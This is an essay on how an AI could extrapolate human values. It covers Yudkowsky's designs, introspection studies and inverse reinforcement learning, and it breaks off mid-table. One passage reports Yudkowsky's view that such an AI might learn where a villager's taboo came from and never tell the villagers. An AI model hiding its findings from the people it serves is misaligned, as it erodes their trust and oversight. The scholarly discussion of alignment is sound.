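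He expected this to be hard, because philosophy is among the most sophisticated subjects there are. He thought a young AI's predictions about shapers were more likely to be "totally useless, or right only by coincidence" than reliable. He suggested letting it practise at very low confidence so that it could learn from its mistakes. He also thought its knowledge of shapers might still be basically useless when it first became able to improve itself very rapidly. If so, programmers would have little chance to test the search while they could still easily correct it.

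### Three layers of human nature

The AI also has to decide what to do with the shapers it finds. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers. The *panhuman* layer contains the complex adaptations shared by at least 99% of people without neurological disorders. The *Gaussian* layer contains quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as levels of ability or the strength of an emotion. The *personality* layer contains everything else, including beliefs and ideas picked up from other people. He wanted the AI's values to rest ultimately on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, with nothing from its programmer's personality layer.

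To combine individuals' preferences into humanity's, he imagines each person's version of a preference as a cloud of points and lays everyone's clouds on top of one another. A preference that people broadly share produces a slightly larger cloud with a clear centre. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out because each one favours a different person, whereas altruistic ones reinforce each other. The villagers' and their rivals' dislike of each other would presumably cancel out, while a general wish that nobody be poisoned would add up.

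In this design, the AI has to identify which layer a value comes from before it can decide whether to build on it. Two programmers may express the same value for reasons that belong to different layers. If the AI had only their verdicts, it could not tell a universal human tendency from a local custom both had learned at school.

However, the scheme depends on a large empirical assumption about universal traits in moral thinking. In 2002 a correspondent called Anand asked what evidence cognitive science had for such traits. In *Re*, his mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2002) cited a chapter by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on why complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. That general argument doesn't show that any particular moral trait is universal. Yudkowsky added that the design assumes only that some set of universal traits exists, and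 leaves the AI to infer it from the individuals it observes.

He also allowed for the possibility that the bet would fail. If necessary, the AI could include social and cultural processes in its foundations, and in principle it could draw on "anything in the past light cone", meaning any event early and near enough to have affected the present. That includes natural selection and the customs of every past community. But the AI could not make use of a distant cause if the evidence for it had disappeared.

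### From tracing causes to running a mind forward

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky no longer talked about shapers and anchors. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be and had grown up further together. When a reader asked whether this meant treating human volitions as data and extending the trends, Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. Ideally, the result would approximate what someone would think after receiving new knowledge, spending a year considering it, or growing up for another fifty years.

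To help Fred get his diamond, the AI only needs to know which box it is in, but to respond to his plan to kill Steve, it needs its model of Fred. The AI finds the hatred behind the plan, computes what Fred would want if the hatred were weaker, and sees that he would repudiate the killing. This is in effect an intervention on the model, since the AI changes one cause and observes how the decision changes.

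An AI with good enough models of the villagers could do the same for the root. In its model of a villager, it could remove her belief that the root is toxic and see whether she still refuses to eat it, then restore the belief and remove her dislike of the rivals. No record of past scoldings could separate the two explanations this way. But the test works only if the parts of the model correspond to the real causes in her mind, which accurate prediction may not require.

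Yudkowsky also had a strong reason not to rely on a list of values. He imagines that what humans care about is a sum of hundreds of drives, *U*₁(*x*), *U*₂(*x*) and so on. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI rough copies, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀, of ten of them. Even if every copy were perfect, the AI would ignore *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅, and might, for example, keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. He admits that human psychology doesn't really run on utility functions, and the number 245 is only illustrative.

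He includes himself among the people who couldn't write the full list. He says he doesn't know "the library of forces which compel me", or which arguments could move him. When he discovers a new part of himself, he judges it with the rest of his mind rather than accepting it blindly. He wanted the AI to extrapolate this process too. So the proposal assumes that people's values have hidden sources, and that discovering one wouldn't settle whether to keep it.

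But the AI might take the hidden drives into account without discovering them. If it ran a sufficiently accurate copy of a mind, *U*₁₁ to *U*₂₄₅ would influence the result whether or not anyone had identified them. The 2004 design therefore requires less than the 2001 design, which has to identify a shaper before it can classify or correct it. The 2004 design only needs the processes to be present in the model, unless it has to change one of them, as with Fred's hatred, and so must identify it.

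Yudkowsky even thought very crude models might be enough to predict some of what humanity wants, because much of the individual detail might make no difference when the AI extrapolates a whole population. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on a proposition in a perfect extrapolation. If such estimates were good enough, it would have little reason to find out why people agreed. He also thought the AI would hurt people by showing them its reasoning, so an AI built this way could learn exactly where the root taboo came from and never tell the villagers.

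### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. For example, you may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI can't compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance result, you would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and you would not understand a long-distance one at all. Fred's box is a short-distance case, and his change of heart about Steve is a medium-distance one.

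Discovering a hidden process could increase distance, since the AI might reach a conclusion through causes that the person has never heard of and finds hard to believe. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make it easier for distant results to prevent things than to bring them about. If there were an 80% chance that our far-future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake for no reason we can understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. That seems sensible for hidden sources too. An unexplained taboo can be a good reason to leave a root alone for now, but not to uproot it everywhere. Two days after writing these rules, however, Yudkowsky worried that they would make it too hard to fix the programmers' initial mistakes, and he no longer wanted them in the starting design if they had that effect.

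### What the makers must supply first

Each of these searches has to start from some prior knowledge. For the 2001 design, Yudkowsky starts with a spelling mistake. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects it. From this the AI can learn that she intended to type something else and that something went wrong between the intention and the keystrokes. It can then learn the same lesson from factual mistakes she later retracts, and eventually from mistakes in her moral reasoning. The AI comes to treat the programmer as a system with parts, any of which might have failed, rather than as a single source of statements.

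The AI also needs standards for what counts as failure. It has to start out valuing altruism, distrusting rationalisation and circular arguments, and intending to absorb its programmers' shapers and revise them. Yudkowsky thought it shouldn't matter where these starting beliefs came from, as long as the AI had them. But they determine what the AI does when it discovers where a value came from. Two AIs could both find that spite sustains the root taboo, and one would discard the taboo while the other, built by people who consider spite a fine motive, would keep it.

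A subtler problem arises when the programmers share a bias that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky gives "deeply buried unconscious prejudice" among programmers as an example of something that could make an AI stop trusting them. He argues that the AI can safely use the programmers' methods to check their claims if errors in the claims and errors in the methods have mostly independent causes. One programmer's odd dislike of snails would probably meet this condition, but a bias that natural selection gave everyone might not, because it could have influenced both our moral views and our ideas about good moral reasoning.

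The AI could at least allow for this. In one of his examples, it reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is a 0.2% chance that evolved biases have led its programmers to overstate all their assurances. Their assurances could not raise its confidence above 99.8% unless it found other grounds for trusting them. This is a reasonable safeguard against overconfidence, but it doesn't help the AI find the bias.

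*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* needs less moral content at the start but still needs a definition of extrapolation. Yudkowsky notes that someone could use the word for a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. The programmers have to choose a first procedure that works well enough to answer very complex questions, and the AI can then use it to work out what better procedure humanity would want. They cannot skip this step by asking for the wisest possible procedure, because, as Yudkowsky writes, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." But the AI can work out what you would consider wise if you knew more, and then ask that better-informed version of you the same question.

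Some readers worried that most people are too nasty to be a good starting point. He replied that anyone who finds people nasty is comparing them with something better, and that this standard is already in a human mind, where the AI could find it. This is a good answer to someone dismayed by their own character, but it doesn't show that most people have such a standard or would act on it. He accepts as a real possibility that only 20% of people are nice in the relevant sense, in which case the extrapolated majority might outvote them.

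### Whether anyone would notice a mistake

In the 2002 reply, Yudkowsky said that the AI should be able to recognize as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong with his earlier design, given its model of him as a fallible programmer. That covers many bugs, but it may not cover a process that nobody suspects, since he may be unable to imagine it either.

His reply includes a sample conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen about what it means if her actions horrify her makers. Their horror usually indicates that they built her wrongly, but selfish programmers might also be horrified to find that they had created an altruist. The programmer distinguishes the two cases by whether the makers would still think her mistaken if they became more intelligent. To apply this test, Aileen would have to extrapolate them correctly, which is the ability in doubt. The programmer's practical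 advice is better. While Aileen is no smarter than her makers, she should assume they are right, because she can usually recover from going along with a mistaken programmer but may not be able to recover from defying a correct one.

In 2004 he wrote that if human judgements depended on some special power of carbon atoms that silicon couldn't match, the attempt would "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements. That seems right, but it covers only failures of prediction. An AI that attributed the root taboo to poison when the true cause was rivalry would predict every scolding correctly until the harmless variety appeared, so its mistake would not be visible before then.

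The best defence of the claim uses spread. A careful AI would consider both explanations, notice that they imply different answers about the harmless root, and report that it couldn't tell what the villagers would want. The underdetermination would then be visible. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do this when an answer was too uncertain, and to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. But this defence works only if the true explanation is among those the AI considers. If the villagers avoid the root because of some third process the AI has never thought of, the poison and rivalry explanations might both lead it to the same wrong answer, and the spread would be small.

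Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and say only yes or no. The judge would see the world the AI planned to create, but might learn nothing about how it had interpreted people's values. The judge's horror would also be an unreliable sign that something had gone wrong. Yudkowsky thought that Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from 1800 might have vetoed the end of slavery. A mistaken extrapolation that confirmed the judge's existing opinions, on the other hand, would probably pass.

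Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal that includes a signed note by Yudkowsky from 2023, is much more cautious. It recommends extrapolation only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated goal, and suggests that a first AI should carry out limited tasks instead. It says that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" now seem "complicated and value-laden", so the AI might first have to learn what its makers mean by them. Finding unknown values remains an aim. The article mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, which runs from life and health to happiness and then 25 more items, and holds that only an analysis of human minds could complete it.

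The article also weakens the case for visible failure. In 2004 Yudkowsky would have allowed programmers perhaps three attempts at a definition. Arbital warns that if they took a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Testing removes only the definitions whose faults it can detect. A mistake about the source of a value could easily go undetected, since it can leave all the familiar judgements unchanged.

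Thomas Cederborg found a different kind of serious flaw in a method for combining people's extrapolated wishes. The article had suggested that people could bargain through something like a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's original version, each participant has an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good outcome is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1% use all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm.

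In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement the proposal. The best reply to Cederborg is to choose a different starting point for the bargaining, since his objection doesn't apply to the extrapolation of each individual. A defender can also point out that Cederborg found the flaw on paper, before anyone had built the system. But he could find it by studying the written rules, whereas a critic would need evidence about the villagers to catch a mistake about what sustains the root taboo.

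## What people's reports and choices reveal about their values

The easiest evidence to gather about the root taboo is what the villagers say when asked about it and what they do when offered the root. Psychologists have tested people's reports by secretly changing something that affects their judgements and then asking them to explain those judgements. Computer scientists have studied how much an observer could learn about a person's aims from a complete record of their choices.

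### Choosing stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

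In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which hints at "Tide", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked whether the pairs had affected them, about a third said they probably had. These reports weren't good evidence of awareness, because for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than double the number probably influenced.

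Some people even reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. But most students who saw the warm version found the same appearance and accent attractive, so it was disliking the teacher that had made students find his accent irritating.

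Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own judgements by estimating which causes are plausible, much as a stranger would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor. They varied details such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders, who hadn't read the application, guessed how much such details would influence a person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

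| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders also guessed correctly, presumably because everyone learns that good grades are a sign of intelligence. Both groups were wrong in much the same way about what had influenced the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

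We could test the villagers' explanation the same way, by telling strangers one sentence about the root taboo and asking them to explain it. If the strangers give the same explanation, the villagers may still be right, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence of it, because everyone could be relying on the same general idea of why people avoid foods.

These studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who says that his mother uses Tide may also be naming a real cause, perhaps a more important one than the word pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.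 If so, introspection may deserve more trust than it gets, but it is still not much help in finding the causes.

### Running out of reasons

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues looked for moral judgements that people hold but cannot defend. In an unpublished study from 2000, they gave students at the University of Virginia a story, written so that nobody comes to harm, about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have protected sex while travelling abroad. The interviewer answered each objection until the student had no more reasons to offer. For example, if a student said the siblings might have deformed children, the interviewer replied that they had used contraception (*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes the method). According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20% of the students said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32% did after the questioning.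 Most still condemned it after running out of reasons, which Haidt called *moral dumbfounding*.

The students reacted similarly to a story about cannibalism. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, they also strongly resisted drinking juice after a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in it, and signing an agreement to give the experimenter their souls after they died. Haidt concluded from the results that intuition produces moral judgements like these and that people look for reasons afterwards.

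Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged this interpretation. People can read that an act was harmless and not believe it. A student who still thought the siblings would regret the act had a reason for condemning it, even though the interviewer refused to accept that reason. Of the 14 people in the study who really had no supporting reason, only 3 disapproved of the siblings. On this view, dumbfounding is rare because most people who condemn Julie and Mark can say why.

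But someone can have a reason that didn't cause their judgement. The students in the word-pair study, for example, really did have mothers who used Tide. Other evidence favours Haidt. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund's report that a distracting task made people dumbfounded more often without changing their judgements, and cites a 2023 study that also found an effect of distraction. If the judgements had depended on the reasoning that the task disrupted, they should probably have changed too. The question remains open, and the answer depends largely on whether researchers can tell which of people's reasons caused their judgements.

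The interviewer may also have been asking about the wrong thing. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were more often at a loss to say why they condemned an act when it was offensive but harmless than when it was harmful. They were much less often at a loss to explain what the offensive act revealed about the person who did it. A villager might have no idea what is wrong with eating the root, but have plenty to say about the sort of person who would eat it. An AI that traced its programmers' anchors by asking questions would need to try several different kinds of questions like these before concluding that somebody had no reason.

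Written records can contain even less. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Scottish committee took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee said there was "no public interest" in pursuing the matter and did not respond to the petition's arguments. Anyone who learned human values from such records would learn the verdict but almost nothing about what led to it.

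### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that people will sometimes explain a moral opinion they never expressed. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime.

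Each participant then turned back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explained them. The researchers had secretly reversed two of the three. The original statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the page. When the participant folded the page over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed a new set. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to do so.

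Participants missed more than half of these reversals, even though the researchers counted a reversal as detected if someone claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Independent raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the participants' explanations, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own stated opinion at least once.

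Indifference doesn't fully explain why people missed the reversals. They were more likely to notice a reversal if they had answered strongly, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers, where a 1 in effect became a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Politically active people noticed reversals more often on current controversies than on general principles, so experience of arguing about an issue may help.

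This effect, which researchers call choice blindness, also occurs outside morality. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then sometimes received the other photograph. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have since replicated the effect in various domains.

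Hall and his co-authors suggest that people may be more flexible than surveys imply. They don't conclude that the participants had no real attitudes, since that would mean that about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Still, the results are a problem for anyone who relies on people's explanations. A fluent defence of a reversed answer cannot describe the process that produced the original one, and a transcript would offer no reliable way to tell that defence from an accurate explanation.

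### What people report accurately

Still, people often know a good deal about how they make a decision. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people usually know what they are paying attention to, what they feel, what they plan and what has happened to them. They also found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, to some extent, which facts they relied on, though perhaps only because their training had taught them what to rely on.

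Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people a better chance to show what they knew. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and calculated how closely each person's reported weights matched them.

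The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Many participants had an easy task because they had considered only one attribute, but without them the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The 147 decision scientists who predicted the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid the observer to work out that person's weights. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though they were not paid for accuracy. This suggests that they had some private access to their own decisions. They were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% described their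 method fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The results don't directly contradict those of Nisbett and Wilson, because the participants were reporting on different things. The renters deliberately compared homes on a list of nine attributes they had been given, while the shoppers had no reason to think about the order of the stockings. A hidden process is much more like the order of the stockings, since nobody would know to put it on the list.

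A renter can correctly report that she gave kitchens a lot of weight when choosing a home without explaining how she came to care about them. She may have grown up in a house where everyone gathered in the kitchen, or she may have seen many advertisements for them.

### Working backwards from choices

An investigator who distrusts people's explanations might prefer to study what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring someone's aims from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a computer learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

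The method needs an assumption about how reward leads to action. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If a villager choosing between a yam and the forbidden root takes the yam nine times out of ten, then under this assumption the yam is worth more to her by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Even if people never made mistakes, their behaviour wouldn't determine a single reward function. Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling them all, changes neither the best course of action nor the order of preference, so this ambiguity is harmless. A worse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced in their 2000 paper, is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. If nothing matters to the villager, taking the yam is as good as taking the root or doing anything else.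 Early methods avoided this answer by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

More observations can remove much of the remaining uncertainty if the person always acts optimally. If a villager carries yams home past a well, she may value the yams, the water or the walk, and moving the well would help to show which. But real people forget things, act on impulse and hold false beliefs in systematic ways. Models of noisy rationality treat these errors as random, so a researcher who uses one will infer that a smoker who relapses every January values relapsing.

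### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming that people are rational. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The *planner* *p*, which includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns any reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer sees the person's actual policy, π, and has to work out both *p* and *R*. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π whenever *p*(*R*) = π.

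If the villager now takes the yam every time, at least three pairs fit her behaviour perfectly, and a helpful AI would act differently under each.

| How she chooses | Value of the yam to her | Value of the root to her | What she takes | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what she values most | 1 | 0 | Yam | Yam |
| Takes what she values least | −1 | 0 | Yam | Root |
| Takes the yam whatever she values | 0 | 0 | Yam | Either |

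The zeros in the last row could be any numbers, because this planner ignores the reward. So every reward function is compatible with every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in one line by noting that, for any policy, we can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the villager's whole policy and can predict what she would do in every situation, including one where a harmless variety of the root appears. The observer could therefore tell whether she refuses the root because of poison or rivalry. Suppose it is rivalry, and she refuses even the harmless root for as long as her rivals eat it. She would behave this way whether she values being different from them, in which case rivalry belongs in *R*, or would enjoy the root but resentment stops her, in which case it belongs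 in *p*.

Someone trying to extrapolate a person's values could discover the hidden process behind a choice and still not know whether to treat it as one of those values or as an obstacle to them. In Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, the AI treats the hatred as an obstacle because Fred himself believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Without that belief, his plan to kill Steve could also mean that he values revenge.

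Choosing cautiously doesn't solve the AI's problem either. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. In the example of the yam and the root, if rewards range from −1 to 1, the worst mistake is to serve a food worth −1 when the other was worth 1, which is a loss of 2. An AI that always serves yams risks that loss. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever food she prefers, and no other plan has a better worst case.

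### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor doesn't help to rule out these pairs, even implausible ones such as the one in which the villager consistently picks what she values least.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, written *K*. In any pair that fits the villager, applying the planner to the reward produces her policy, so a program for the pair needs only a little extra code to output the policy. This means *K*(π) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) plus a small constant. The three silly pairs are also easy to build from the policy. For example, the rational one needs a reward of 1 for whatever the villager does in each situation and 0 for anything else, plus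 an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward. Its complexity is therefore at most *K*(π) plus another small constant. So no pair that fits the villager can be much simpler than the silly ones.

The anti-rational explanation is especially hard to rule out. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Adding two minus signs to a program that gives the true account of the villager would therefore produce the opposite account, which would fit her behaviour just as well. Because the two programs are almost the same length, a preference for short programs gives little basis for telling what she wants from what she most wants to avoid.

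These proofs depend on the programming language being reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stood for the true account of human values, making that account the simplest by far, but only if they already knew what it was.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any account we'd find sensible is considerably more complex than the silly ones, though they call this a conjecture and don't prove it. A sensible account has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include such differences and settle questions on which people disagree, such as what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically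 different ways, and some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, an AI that favoured simpler accounts would choose a wrong one. Even without the conjecture, the proofs show that simplicity can't identify the right one.

### Assuming something about mistakes

Despite this result, people infer what others want all the time, and often agree with each other. When a man walks into a glass door, for example, we assume he did it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few would be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

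Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If someone buys a doughnut whenever they pass the shop but takes a longer route to avoid it, such a model can infer that they would rather not eat doughnuts but give in to temptation. This is much better than assuming that the person loves doughnuts, but it works only for biases that somebody thought to include.

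A later approach starts by assuming that the person is close to noisily rational, then lets a flexible planner adapt to their systematic errors. This allows it to account for biases that nobody has named, but separating errors from values now depends largely on the starting assumption. If a bias regularly moves people far from what looks rational, the method may mistake it for an unusual preference. Wrong assumptions are also dangerous because an AI may act on them with great confidence.

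The most natural remedy is to combine choices with reports. The villager can say that she hates the root, and we can learn a lot from her statement if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth. That assumption is weaker than assuming that people choose rationally. A strict sceptic would object that her statement adds nothing, since speaking is a kind of behaviour and so is already part of the policy. A planner that makes her take what she values least could also make her say the opposite of what she feels. But assuming that people usually try to tell the truth seems much more plausible than supposing that she gets both her food and her words backwards.

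In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's reports and choices mostly agreed about which attributes mattered, which would be a strange coincidence if neither had much to do with what people valued. But the researchers estimated the weights by assuming that people choose homes with the attributes they value, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for that assumption. Reports and choices together are also weakest as evidence when a hidden process influences the choice. The shoppers' choices and reports disagreed, and we accept the experimenters' explanation over the shoppers' only because we're sure that nobody values stockings for being on the right.

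### Values that explain other values

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) adds an assumption about how values fit together. De Font-Reaulx starts with a different problem, which is that people care about far more things than their behaviour ever has a chance to show. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so no record of his behaviour shows that he would hate it. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would hate it too, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that almost everyone values.

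De Font-Reaulx argues that many values depend on others in this way. Someone called Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having flu and believes that the vaccine will help. He writes the total value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over the outcomes *x* that *o* affects,

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake, and the impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 40% to 10%. Without the vaccine she expects −4, and with it −1, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her even if she gets no pleasure from the needle.

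Standard inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss the reasons a person values something. A program that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, or that she would skip the injection if she turned out to be immune. De Font-Reaulx wants value learning to record why a person values something as well as how much, and cites a large body of neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values in roughly this way.

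This is a good answer to his own problem. If an AI knew that the villager avoids the root to protect her health, and that she believes it's toxic, it could predict that she'd accept a harmless variety once she trusted that it was harmless, even if the AI had never seen her react to one. The structure also supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, namely that people pursue their deeper values in a broadly rational way. That assumption counts against the idea that the villager always takes what she values least.

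A villager's refusal to eat a root may not reveal the deeper value behind it. She might avoid the root for her health, if she thinks it toxic, or because she wants to be unlike her rivals. An AI that sees only the refusal could infer either motive. De Font-Reaulx accepts that behaviour leaves such questions open, and suggests using what we already know about a person's beliefs and values to judge which explanation is more likely. If the AI has heard the villager worry about poison but never mention her rivals, it will favour health. That inference would be reasonable, but it could easily be wrong if rivalry is the motive she hasn't noticed.

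A person's chain of reasons also ends at values they can't explain. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. In the formula, such values appear as *r*(*o*), which the AI has to estimate. Even a perfect estimate would show only how much the man hates pain, not what made him hate it, because evolution, his upbringing and his culture could each have produced the same number.

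## Whether predicting values in new conditions requires knowing their causes

Someone who knows how much a man hates pain can predict that he will want an anaesthetic at the dentist's, whatever made him hate it. Extrapolation asks harder questions. The argument for basing it on the processes behind people's values, and not only on their judgements and choices, goes roughly like this:

1. Extrapolation asks what people would value in conditions that nobody has observed.
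2. Patterns in people's past judgements and choices can break when conditions change.
3. Only a model of what causes the judgements and choices shows which patterns will hold.
4. So a sound extrapolation needs a model of those causes.

Most people would agree that extrapolation deals with unobserved conditions and that old patterns can break. They disagree about whether predicting values in new conditions requires a model of what causes those values, and much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a model.

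### Asking about a harmless root

Suppose that if toxicity sustains the root taboo, 90% of villagers condemn eating a poisonous root and 10% condemn eating one that isn't poisonous. If rivalry sustains it, 90% condemn eating a root that the rivals eat and 10% condemn eating one that they don't. So far, the rivals have eaten all the poisonous roots and none of the others, so the two theories have always made the same predictions. Ten thousand old answers would be equally probable under both theories and would give no reason to prefer either.

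Now a harmless variety appears, and the rivals eat that too. An investigator asks ten villagers about it separately, and eight condemn eating it. The probability of their answers is 0.9⁸ × 0.1² on the rivalry theory and 0.1⁸ × 0.9² on the toxicity theory. Dividing the first number by the second gives

9⁸ ÷ 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441.

The answers are over half a million times as probable if rivalry sustains the taboo as they are if toxicity does. Even someone who initially thought toxicity was a thousand times as likely as rivalry should now favour rivalry by about 531 to 1.

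If all the villagers are repeating what the elder told them, the investigator has only one independent answer, and a single condemnation changes the odds by a factor of 9. The villagers must also believe that the new root is harmless, because those who fear poison will condemn any root they think is poisonous. The calculation compares only two theories. The table adds two more: that either cause is enough to sustain the taboo, and that the villagers condemn the root purely from habit.

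| What sustains the taboo | Poisonous, rivals eat it | Harmless, rivals eat it | Poisonous, rivals avoid it | Harmless, rivals avoid it |
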